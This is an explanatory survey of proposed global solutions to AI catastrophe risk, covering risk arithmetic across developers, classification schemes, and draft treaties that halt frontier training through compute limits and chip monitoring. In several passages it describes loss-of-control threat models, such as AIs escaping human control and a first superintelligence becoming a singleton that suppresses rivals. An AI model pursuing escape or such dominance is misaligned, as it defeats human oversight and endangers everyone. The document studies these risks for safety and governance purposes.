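# Global solutions to the AI safety problem: the proposed approaches and what each assumes

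## Why making one AI safe is not enough

A global solution to the AI safety problem is a plan that would keep every advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. Most technical research on AI safety has the narrower aim of making one particular system safe. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for systems far more capable than people. Even if one laboratory managed it, other laboratories' systems could still be dangerous, because their safety would depend on the methods those laboratories used.

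### Terms and dangers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches humans across essentially all intellectual tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses almost the same definition. Superintelligence is an AI much more capable than humans at all of those tasks. According to an old argument, AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual tasks would design better machines, and those would do the same. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces this idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the mathematician I. J. Good.

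Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers or humanity intend, including when nobody is watching it. Developers' aims may differ from humanity's, so an AI can serve its owner faithfully and still be a danger to everyone else. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI. They measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

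*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the four catastrophes that dominate the discussion. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals at odds with human interests and people cannot regain control of them. The second is misuse, in which a malicious or careless person uses AI to cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. The third is a war between great powers, fought over AI or with it. The fourth, often called lock-in, is a regime using AI to make a tyranny permanent.

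The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that many AIs with different aims could slip out of human control separately, compete with one another, and still end up collectively holding all the power. Loss of control therefore doesn't require a single malicious AI or a plot. Humans came to dominate other species in much the same way, without any group of humans coordinating it.

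Researchers disagree about how likely these dangers are. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. Bengio and colleagues report that their contributors disagree about how severe the risks may become. Alignment also affects the four dangers differently. It directly reduces the chance of losing control, but an AI that does exactly what a terrorist or a dictator wants makes misuse and tyranny worse.

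### Local and global solutions

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) named the distinction between local and global solutions. A local solution, such as alignment or "boxing" (confining an AI so that it cannot act on the outside world), affects only one AI. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. Turchin and colleagues observe that most proposals in the literature are local. These proposals explain how to make a given system safe but not what happens when somebody else builds a different one. To become global, a local solution needs a transfer mechanism that spreads it to the whole world. Their two main examples are an international agreement and the rise of the first AI to sole global power.

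An alignment method that one laboratory invents and applies to everything it builds is a local solution, however well it works. Carlsmith calls success of this kind "very much not enough" to prevent a loss of control, even in the near term. Another developer's AI may already be out of control by then, the careful laboratory may hold too small a share of the world's power to matter, or its method may be too slow to keep pace with reckless rivals. Carlsmith still thinks the achievement is worth a great deal, because a safe superintelligence could advise on the wider problem, including how to coordinate governments or design the next generation of systems. That advice would help the laboratory look for a transfer mechanism but would not itself be one, since somebody would still have to get it adopted elsewhere.

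One global solution is a treaty that requires every developer to use the same safety method. The method would make each AI safe, and the treaty would extend its use to other countries. This works only if every country able to build advanced AI joins, the parties can detect cheating, and the method works on systems quite unlike the one its inventors tested. Using the same method everywhere also means that a hidden flaw in it would be present in every AI at once.

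In a third case, the first superintelligence suppresses all its rivals and becomes a singleton, a single decision-making authority that can prevent any threat to its own control. This requires no treaty, because the system's dominance would make its safety global. Turchin and colleagues think the idea is intrinsically risky. An AI built in the United States would have to stop the creation of another in China, which international law might well treat as an act of war. Even the intention to build such an AI could provoke a pre-emptive strike. If the rival AIs were already well advanced, they would resist, and humanity could perish in the fighting. If the first AI turned out to be misaligned, its dominance would spread the failure instead of the safety. A plan can therefore be global in reach without being ethical or even survivable.

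A peer reviewer objected that the article by Turchin and colleagues took the present political order for granted, though AI might upset it. The researchers responded by stating explicitly that they assume the world's political structure will be roughly the same when AI surpasses humans as it is now. The objection is strong because the mechanisms for transferring safety from one AI to others are mostly political. A treaty, for example, requires governments that can sign it and make their own companies obey.

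### The arithmetic of ten developers

A small calculation shows how little one developer's care can achieve. Turchin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that around ten major companies did most AI research, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced AI in 2025, so ten developers is about the right number. Let each carry a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. (The 10% is invented for the sake of the example; nothing below depends on its being accurate.) If the risks are independent, the chance that all ten avoid catastrophe is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

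$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Now one developer makes a heroic effort and cuts its own risk to 1%. The total becomes

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.9^{9} \approx 62\%.$$

A tenfold improvement at one company has bought the world about three and a half percentage points. Cutting that company's risk to zero would bring the total only to 61%. The picture changes as more developers adopt the method:

| Developers at 1% risk (the rest at 10%) | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
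|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 9 | 18% |
| 10 | 10% |

In the last two rows, a single holdout among ten developers nearly doubles the remaining danger, which matters for anyone designing a treaty. The number of developers matters too, because a hundred at 1% each produce a total risk of about 63%, roughly the same as ten at 10% each. If dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, growth in the number of developers can cancel out large improvements in their methods.

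Independence here means that one developer's failure makes another's no more or less likely. Real developers' risks are surely not independent, because they train similar systems in similar ways and read the same research. At the opposite extreme, all ten risks have one shared cause, such as a common flaw in the standard training method, and the developers fail together or not at all. The total risk is then 10% rather than 65%. Even in this case, a careful developer that removes the flaw from its own system does not lower the total, because the other nine still have a 10% chance of failing together.

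A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that alignment is very hard, in which case each developer has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that otherwise there is no danger. Each developer's overall risk is still 10%, but the total risk that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 20%, because at least one almost certainly will if alignment is very hard. If one developer cuts its own risk tenfold, the total falls by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Shared causes of failure therefore reduce the total risk, but they also make one developer's caution matter even less.

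Making one company's AI safe reduces the world's risk more if that company will dominate. If one company is certain to get far ahead and prevent everyone else from building dangerous AI, the world's risk equals that company's risk, and cutting it from 10% to 1% cuts the total by the same amount. This is the best case for working on local solutions alone, but it depends on the careful company winning. If ten companies each carry a 10% risk and are equally likely to become dominant, cutting one company's risk to 1% lowers the total only to 9.1%. These figures also leave out any danger from suppressing the other nine.

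### The vulnerable world argument

In the calculation, every developer is at least trying to avoid disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers a technology so dangerous that a few actors who don't try to avoid disaster, or who want it, are enough to cause it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

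Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, and by Bostrom's count only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the central thought experiment, anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and a ban on nuclear physics would lead people to guess at the reason. Confiscating all the glass would be nearly impossible, and a small number of extortionists and nihilists could destroy many cities.

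Bostrom's hypothesis generalises from this case. If technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

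- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone abhors.
- The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

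Bostrom claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim to have shown that it is true.

Bostrom's argument covers more than AI, but AI could plausibly create each of the main kinds of vulnerability it describes. A model that helps a lone person make a plague resembles the easy bomb. Bostrom also names AI among the technologies that might one day reward whichever state strikes first. A system that escapes its well-meaning builders is an accident with a hidden cause. One actor's caution does essentially nothing to stop the lone killer and little to stop the arms race. It can prevent the accident, but only if less careful people do not rush to build the same kind of system.

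Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise such a world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger preventive policing, and much stronger global governance. He argues that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing especially dangerous lines of work makes sense. Changing motives would achieve little. Halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could, might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how few of them it would take to cause devastation with a given technology. That leaves policing and governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, with software checking the feed for suspicious acts. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1%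 of world output.

Many readers conclude that total surveillance and world government would be worse than the dangers they are meant to prevent. Bostrom concedes that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters, and that a world government would be a single point of failure, with no rival left to demonstrate a better way. Lasting tyranny is itself one of the four catastrophes that a global solution should prevent. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people whom the surveillance is meant to catch. The effect is named after a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. A novel is weak evidence for how large this effect would be, but it does illustrate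 a flaw in any estimate that assumes the number of would-be destroyers stays fixed as policing grows harsher. Ćirković would prefer that researchers map dangerous technologies in advance and that governments work against totalitarian movements, and he offers both as additions to Bostrom's remedies.

The objection is strongest against universal surveillance, which AI may not require. The easy bomb uses materials that are everywhere, such as glass and batteries, but training the most capable AI takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher note. In that respect it seems closer to enriching uranium. Watching large data centres would intrude on ordinary life far less than watching every person. Barnett and Scher warn that this dependence on chips could change. If it did, AI would be more like the easy bomb, and the same unpleasant remedies would be back under consideration.

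### What counts as success

A plan can prevent extinction and still leave a world that few people would choose. Turchin and colleagues rank the possible outcomes in five levels:

1. "Last man": at least one human survives, perhaps as a computer copy of a mind or as an exhibit in a kind of zoo.
2. "AI survivors": a group of people lives on and may rebuild civilisation to some extent.
3. "No AI": no catastrophe occurs because nobody builds AGI or superintelligence, whether owing to a ban or because the technology stalls.
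4. "Better now": civilisation keeps almost its present form and gains cures for disease, slower ageing, less crime and more material goods.
5. "Infinite good": a benevolent superintelligence realises human values to a degree that people today cannot describe.

They count the upper three as acceptable and reject the others, which involve enormous suffering and a continuing risk of extinction. They nonetheless advise against aiming for "no AI", because they think losing the benefits would make it unethical and the pressure to build AI would make it fail. Carlsmith is more willing to accept safety without the benefits of superintelligence, a "costly non-failure" that is worse than "victory" but worth taking if necessary. Barnett and Scher would halt development, possibly for decades, until the field has justified confidence that it can resume safely. On that view "no AI" is a stage on the way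 to something better, and a temporary stop gives up far fewer benefits than a permanent one.

These rankings affect which plan a person should prefer, even when people agree on the facts. Suppose that catastrophe has a value of 0 and "better now" a value of 1. Suppose also that a permanent ban has an 80% chance of holding, that building AI under safeguards has a 60% chance of reaching "better now", and that either plan ends in catastrophe if it fails. Someone who values a world without AI at 0.9 scores the ban at 0.72 against 0.60 for building, and chooses the ban. Someone who values it at 0.5, perhaps because AI-driven medicine might have saved lives, scores the ban at 0.40 and chooses to build. The two plans score equally for someone who values a world without AI at 0.75. Better forecasts of whether the ban would hold can move that threshold, but they can't settle how much a person should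 value a world without AI.

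## Ways of sorting the proposals

Published lists of proposals run to dozens of ideas, from treaties and chip controls to computer copies of human minds. Most are neither bans on AI nor plans to build it under safeguards. Researchers have sorted the proposals in at least six ways. Each scheme groups plans by one feature, so two plans grouped together in one scheme can be separated in another. This matters because readers tend to judge a whole class by its best-known member. Someone who files a slowdown under "bans", for instance, may reject it for reasons that apply only to a permanent ban.

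### Where the safeguard sits

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts proposals by where the safeguard is. Societal proposals concern what people and institutions do. External constraints, such as boxing, restrict an AI from outside. Internal constraints are built into the AI's design, for example by making it learn human values and act on them.

Turchin and colleagues count most of the proposals in the survey as local because external and internal constraints both apply to a particular machine. Almost every global plan therefore falls into the societal category, and readers have to use its five subdivisions to tell these plans apart: doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities, and relinquishing the technology.

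The subdivisions overlap and are better read as possible parts of one plan. A review board with the power to ban all AGI research counts as regulation, but such a ban would also be relinquishment. A network of AGIs that polices other AGIs counts as regulation too, but it would work only if someone had designed the policing AGIs to be safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that the proposals they review are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and that the best course may combine several. They also argue that integrating AGIs into society cannot succeed without internal constraints, because human institutions alone could not enforce the rules on machines more powerful than they are.

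"Doing nothing" is an odd item on the list. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it requires confidence in at least one of four claims: that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. Only the second would mean the world is safe, while the others are reasons for not trying to make it safe.

### Who ends the danger

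Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, begins with the passage of time. A fast takeoff is a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If every AI project carries some risk of a catastrophe from such a jump, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. As in the calculation with ten developers, the chances of avoiding catastrophe multiply. If each project independently carries a risk $p$, the chance of surviving $n$ projects is

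$$S_n = (1-p)^n.$$

If each project carried a 2% risk, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of survival would drop below one half at the 35th project. Lowering the risk to 1% would only postpone that point to the 69th. Because new projects keep arriving, the chance of survival approaches zero as long as the risk per project stays above some fixed level greater than zero.

Dewey therefore sorts strategies by who or what could end the period of risk, and finds four plausible classes:

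- international coordination;
- a sovereign AI, meaning a superintelligence that acts independently on a global scale;
- an AI-empowered project, whose members use powerful AI to do the job themselves;
- some other decisive technological advantage.

A strategy also has to work if a government gets involved, for example by nationalising the project that was meant to carry it out. It also has to allow for projects that cannot or will not pay for proper control of their AI.

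The scheme usefully separates a sovereign AI from an AI-empowered project. Both put one actor in charge, but a sovereign AI must have good aims of its own, while an empowered project gives a group of people enormous power. The scheme is less useful for arrangements that manage a danger without ending it. For example, a standoff between armed rivals has to hold every year, so the formula applies to it with years in place of projects.

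### How many AIs there will be

Turchin and colleagues (2019) argue that all global solutions depend mainly on how many different AI systems will eventually exist, and they sort the solutions into four groups. Under "no AI", a ban or some other obstacle keeps anyone from building AGI. Under "one AI", the first superintelligence becomes a singleton. Under "many AI", a network of AIs keeps any single one from taking over. Under "humans inside AI", people are augmented or form part of the system.

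The groups for zero, one and many AIs would cover every case by themselves. "Humans inside AI" overlaps with them because it describes what the AI is made of rather than how many AIs there are. For example, a single copied human mind that governs the world and prevents rival superintelligences appears under both "one AI", where Turchin and colleagues call it an "AI king", and "humans inside AI".

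"Many" is also a very broad group, ranging from two superintelligences in a cold war, through a few dozen that resemble nation-states, to billions that are each not much more capable than a person. Nobody chooses the number directly. Turchin and colleagues say it depends on how fast AIs improve themselves, how many teams are building them, and whether individual intelligence has an upper limit. If one system improved faster than the rest, a government that set out to spread AI widely could still end up with one dominant system, and its plan would then belong in a different group.

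*Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, an earlier draft of the same work by Turchin and Denkenberger, calls the four groups "levels". The word is unfortunate because it suggests a ranking, and because the draft also uses it for the five grades of outcome and for four degrees of intelligence in an "AI Nanny", a limited AI that would keep the world under control while people worked out how to build something better. The draft's abstract lists four levels, but its summary points mention only three numbers (none, one and many).

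The draft makes a useful distinction, which the published article drops from its classification, between solutions that a local power, such as a state or a foundation, could carry out and those that would need a global authority. Turchin and Denkenberger regard anything that needs a global authority as unworkable at present because the United Nations is weak. Sorting solutions by the number of AIs does not show which kind of power they need. Both versions observe that one group can speed up AI research by itself, whereas slowing it down requires cooperation across the world. But the distinction leaves out coalitions of states, which the draft discusses when it suggests that laws in the most developed countries could stand in for a global ban.

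### What AI does, and what governments do

Alignment researchers also sort hopeful futures by what AI does in them. A superintelligence might run the world according to human values. An AI might instead perform one decisive act on command, such as shutting down every rival project, and then wait for further instructions. Many AIs might each serve a different person or group and keep up with unsafe competitors. Limited AIs might cure diseases and improve daily life while governments hold back anything stronger. Or AIs might help a leading project extend its lead by assisting with its research.

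These futures differ in how independently the AI acts, how large a lead over rivals it needs, whether it can still succeed if safety measures reduce its capability, and whether governments have to coordinate. Sorting them this way helps connect technical research to the future it would serve. For example, someone who designs an AI that only answers questions is probably counting on the decisive act or the research help, and their work is less useful if the plan is for an AI to govern.

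People who work on AI governance often divide the proposals into three groups instead. In cooperative development, national rules and international agreements favour trustworthy developers, who put defensive AI into wide use before dangerous AI spreads. In strategic advantage, one country or alliance races to build aligned AI first and holds off everyone else. In a global moratorium, governments jointly stop or slow the most advanced work. The three approaches differ in whether they allow many developers under common rules, one bloc, or nobody to build advanced AI.

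Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI:

- In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them.
- In "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and seeks control over AI development worldwide.
- In "Light-Touch", private companies continue with little interference, much as in 2025.
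- In "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to damage one another's projects.

Barnett and Scher distinguish the Off Switch, which is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop, from the Halt, which is the use of that capacity. A government can support building the Off Switch without believing that a Halt is needed now or ever will be.

Barnett and Scher use the four scenarios to organise about 400 research questions, and call three of the scenarios reckless. They include Light-Touch because it is likely, at least for a while, although they have seen no credible account of how it could last. They expect reality to mix all four scenarios, and one can also turn into another. A light-touch world may become a national project once governments see what AI can do for their armies, and mutual threats may lead to an agreed Off Switch.

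### Four hard cases

If proposals are sorted by the number of AIs, a treaty that allows only one international project to build advanced AI falls in the same group as a national project that overpowers its rivals, although the treaty relies on consent and inspection and the national project on force. Dewey's scheme suggests classing the treaty as international coordination, which correctly describes how the arrangement begins but leaves out that everyone's safety would then depend on a single project.

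If states threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead, and the threats work, nobody builds a superintelligence, so the outcome belongs under "no AI". But the closest proposal in Turchin and colleagues' list, a cold war with mutual deterrence, is under "many AI", because it involves two superintelligences that already exist and deter each other. Dewey has no class for mutual threats, and only Barnett and Scher give them one.

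A slowdown that companies agree among themselves fits poorly into almost every scheme. Turchin and colleagues list slowdowns under "no AI", yet every company in the agreement is still building AI. They also list slowing the creation of rival AIs as an aid to "one AI", and a general slowdown of AI growth as a way of getting "many". Since a slowdown can help to produce no AI, one AI or many, the number of AIs doesn't define it. Barnett and Scher's Light-Touch category could include an agreement between companies as well as the unrestrained race that the agreement is meant to prevent.

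The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that superintelligence could consist of many narrow AI services, none with goals of its own. Turchin and colleagues put these services under "one AI" because they form a single medium, like a market, and also connect them with "humans inside AI" because people take part in the system. Classifying by the number of AIs fails here because it is unclear what to count. Sotala and Yampolskiy's scheme fits the proposal better, since a lack of goals is a matter of internal design, but this makes the proposal only a local solution. Barnett and Scher's scenarios don't distinguish the services from any other kind of AI, because they classify the behaviour of governments.

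### End states, strategies and policies

Several of these difficulties arise because the lists mix end states, strategies and policies. An end state is a lasting condition of the world in which AI causes no catastrophe. A strategy is a course of action that particular actors could take to reach an end state. A policy is a single measure, such as a rule requiring companies to report large training runs.

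Turchin and colleagues' "no AI" category includes an international ban, a war, and a drain of talent from the field. The ban could be the core of a strategy, but a loss of talent would at most contribute to one. They also use "no AI" for an end state, as one of their five levels of outcome.

Newer proposals also combine the three. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan would slow research, force AI laboratories to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. Slowing research is a strategy, the openness rule is a policy, and a wide spread of power could be part of an end state. The delay could still be a good idea even if power did not stay spread out.

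One policy can serve several strategies. If governments knew where the world's advanced chips were, inspectors could check that a halt was being observed, a national project could measure its lead, and a hostile state could choose targets for sabotage. Similarly, Barnett and Scher note that a national project's efforts to keep powerful AI from spreading would also help to build an Off Switch. Evidence that a policy would work is therefore weak evidence for any one strategy that includes it.

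Some proposals are incomplete. Turchin and colleagues describe an end state in which many AIs police one another, but concede that the main question is how to reach it and whether it would last. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of the Halt. They describe how to stop development but largely leave open how it would resume. One possibility they mention is a single scientific project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Under Turchin and colleagues' scheme, a halt followed by such a project would count as "no AI" for perhaps several decades and then as "one AI".

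Forecasts describe what may happen whatever a given actor prefers. *AI Preparedness*, a report from the European think tank CFG, sets out twenty policy options separately from its five possible trajectories: a plateau, a market dominated by a few large firms, an arms race between the United States and China, international diplomacy, and a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement. It separates them because a government that bets heavily on one trajectory will be unprepared for the others. The separation isn't perfect, since diplomacy is also something governments do. A small European country may reasonably treat an agreement between the United States and China as outside its control, but for those two governments it is a policy choice.

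### Seven classes

Most arguments about a global solution turn on who would go on building the most advanced AI and what would prevent a catastrophe from the systems that other people build. Sorting by these two questions together gives seven classes:

- Halting: nobody builds AI above a set capability or training size until agreed safety conditions are met, and governments enforce the ban.
- Slowing: developers continue, but at a pace that lets safeguards keep up.
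- One controlling project: a single state, alliance or international body builds the most advanced AI and keeps others from doing so, whether by law, force or commercial dominance.
- Deterrence: states stop one another from getting far ahead by threatening sabotage, without having to agree on a ban.
- Many AIs with strong defences: many developers build advanced AI, and defences contain the harm that any one system can do.
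- Spreading safe methods: many developers build advanced AI, and all of them use methods that make their own systems safe.
- Human enhancement: people increase their own abilities, or join themselves to AI, so that AI does not leave them behind.

The treaty with one permitted developer now counts as one controlling project, with law as its means of control. Threats of mutual sabotage count as deterrence, and the companies' agreement counts as slowing. Drexler's AI services belong with many AIs and strong defences, because they still require a way to catch an AI with dangerous goals. The AI Futures Project's plan combines slowing with spreading power among many developers, so the objections to both apply to it.

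These classes also overlap. Slowing and human enhancement mostly provide time or ability for some other plan to use, and a very strict slowdown is hard to distinguish from a halt. They are still worth separating because they rest on different assumptions. A slowdown can fail even if every developer keeps to the agreed pace, because safeguards may not improve in the time gained. Enhancement depends on the technology arriving before AGI, which support from every government would not guarantee.

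The table gives the nearest match in four of the older schemes. "None" means that the scheme has no clear place for the class.

| Class | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Dewey | Turchin and colleagues | Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | Societal: regulation or relinquishment | International coordination | No AI | Off Switch and Halt |
| Slowing | Societal: regulation | None | No AI, one AI or many AI | Light-Touch, if companies agree it themselves |
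| One controlling project | Societal or internal, depending on the plan | Sovereign AI or AI-empowered project | One AI | US National Project |
| Deterrence | None | None | Many AI, if the AIs already exist | Threat of Sabotage |
| Many AIs with strong defences | Societal: integration or regulation | None | Many AI | Light-Touch |
| Spreading safe methods | Societal and internal together | International coordination, if by treaty | One AI, as help for other developers | None |
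| Human enhancement | Societal: enhancement | None | Humans inside AI | None |

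## Halting the most capable AI by treaty

A halt applies only to AI above a set limit, so people can keep using existing AI and building smaller systems. Under a slowdown, the most advanced AI keeps improving, but more slowly. A halt ends once developers meet agreed safety conditions, whereas *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats permanent renunciation as a treaty with no condition for relaxing the limits. Some researchers do favour never building AI above certain levels (Finke, 2026).

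A badly designed halt can turn into a slowdown or a renunciation. Finke points out that a limit on computing power alone would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their algorithms and training data. The result would be a slowdown. A halt with conditions that nobody can ever meet amounts to renunciation.

### From a rejected idea to draft treaties

In 2019 Turchin and colleagues dismissed a ban as unethical and unlikely to work. Miotti (2023) outlined one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would prohibit AI systems trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and regulate those above $10^{21}$. They would also ban AGI and superintelligence, however little computing power these needed. A new international agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely, but Miotti left the agency's design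 to later negotiations. In 2024 Miotti and three co-authors published a broader plan, *A Narrow Path*, which begins with measures meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.

The idea reached a wider public in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. It probably drew so many signatures partly because signatories did not have to agree on a threshold, an inspection body or a penalty.

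In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Even a complete victory would bind only these five American companies, so the lawsuit is not a global solution.

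The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected to the Statement on similar grounds, warning that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The head of Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence there, with more than $53 billion of investment. Supporters of a treaty mostly agree with the warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Scher and colleagues think a pact between the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

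### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted the most complete design for a halt. It has fifteen articles, each with commentary and precedents from arms control.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and both would have to consent to any decision. A technical body would do the daily work and could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. The rule would also let either government block tighter limits. Surprise inspections would need consensus too, so each country could veto inspections on its own territory. The draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies to make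 up for this.

The limits on training come in three bands:

- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP, anyone may train an AI without asking.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, the developer must hand over the code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above $10^{24}$, training is illegal, apart from exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

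The upper limit was already below the state of the art in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computing goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A separate limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP covers further training of older models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and no government could withdraw the many whose developers had published the files needed to run them.

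To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing AI. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and the Council could cap annual production.

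The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered chips that inspectors would miss, and more efficient AI chips. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, stays legal if it does not make AI more capable in general.

Governments would first impose sanctions and visa bans on violators. If those failed, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members could also take these actions against countries that never signed. A country may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that time it must give up or disable its large chip clusters. It could still be attacked after withdrawing if it tried to build superintelligence.

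Scher and colleagues concede that no government would sign the agreement today, so they propose reaching it in stages. The United States and China might begin with joint declarations and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then privately disclose their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs, and later negotiate limits and test the inspection methods. The full agreement would take effect only after these steps. The obvious problem is that this process takes time. Scher and colleagues mention that the START nuclear treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent negotiation, and limits written for the AI of one year can be badly out of date a few years later.

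### Sixteen chips and a moving threshold

An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second in training, if it runs at half its top speed in a low-precision number format. Sixteen of them, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, therefore manage about $1.6\times10^{16}$. The time they need to reach the lower limit is

$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.6\times10^{16}} \approx 6.3\times10^{5}\ \text{seconds},$$

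or about a week. The upper limit is a hundred times higher and takes them about two years. Somebody with the largest legal unmonitored cluster could easily do a run that needs permission, but would have to keep the machines busy for two years to complete a banned one.

The same arithmetic sets the draft's timetable for finding chips:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | When authorities aim to register it |
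|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Authorities would try to find each cluster before its owner could finish a banned training run. They would need to know about the largest clusters before the agreement takes effect, but the agreement gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips.

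All of these times assume that algorithms stand still. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes sixteen chips two years at the signing takes them eight months a year later, 27 days after three years and nine days after four. The unmonitored band catches up with the banned one when

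$$3^{t} = 100, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2\ \text{years}.$$

From then on, a run too small to need permission would produce an AI as capable as the smallest one the treaty originally banned. After five years, a single H100 could do it in seven weeks. If efficiency only doubled each year, the limit would last 6.6 years, and if it rose fivefold each year, the limit would last less than three. Progress is also uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, raised efficiency by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two ordinary years of progress. The limit could also last longer than these figures suggest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that several of the most important innovations bring different gains at small and large scale, so an average taken from big models may not hold for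 a cluster of sixteen chips.

Miotti proposed lowering the thresholds at yearly conferences. That works as long as a dangerous training run needs a big data centre. Once it needs only a few dozen chips, inspectors have to look for ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think 10,000 chips are easy to find, but fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Eventually home computers would be powerful enough for a dangerous training run, and Scher and colleagues consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if it were possible.

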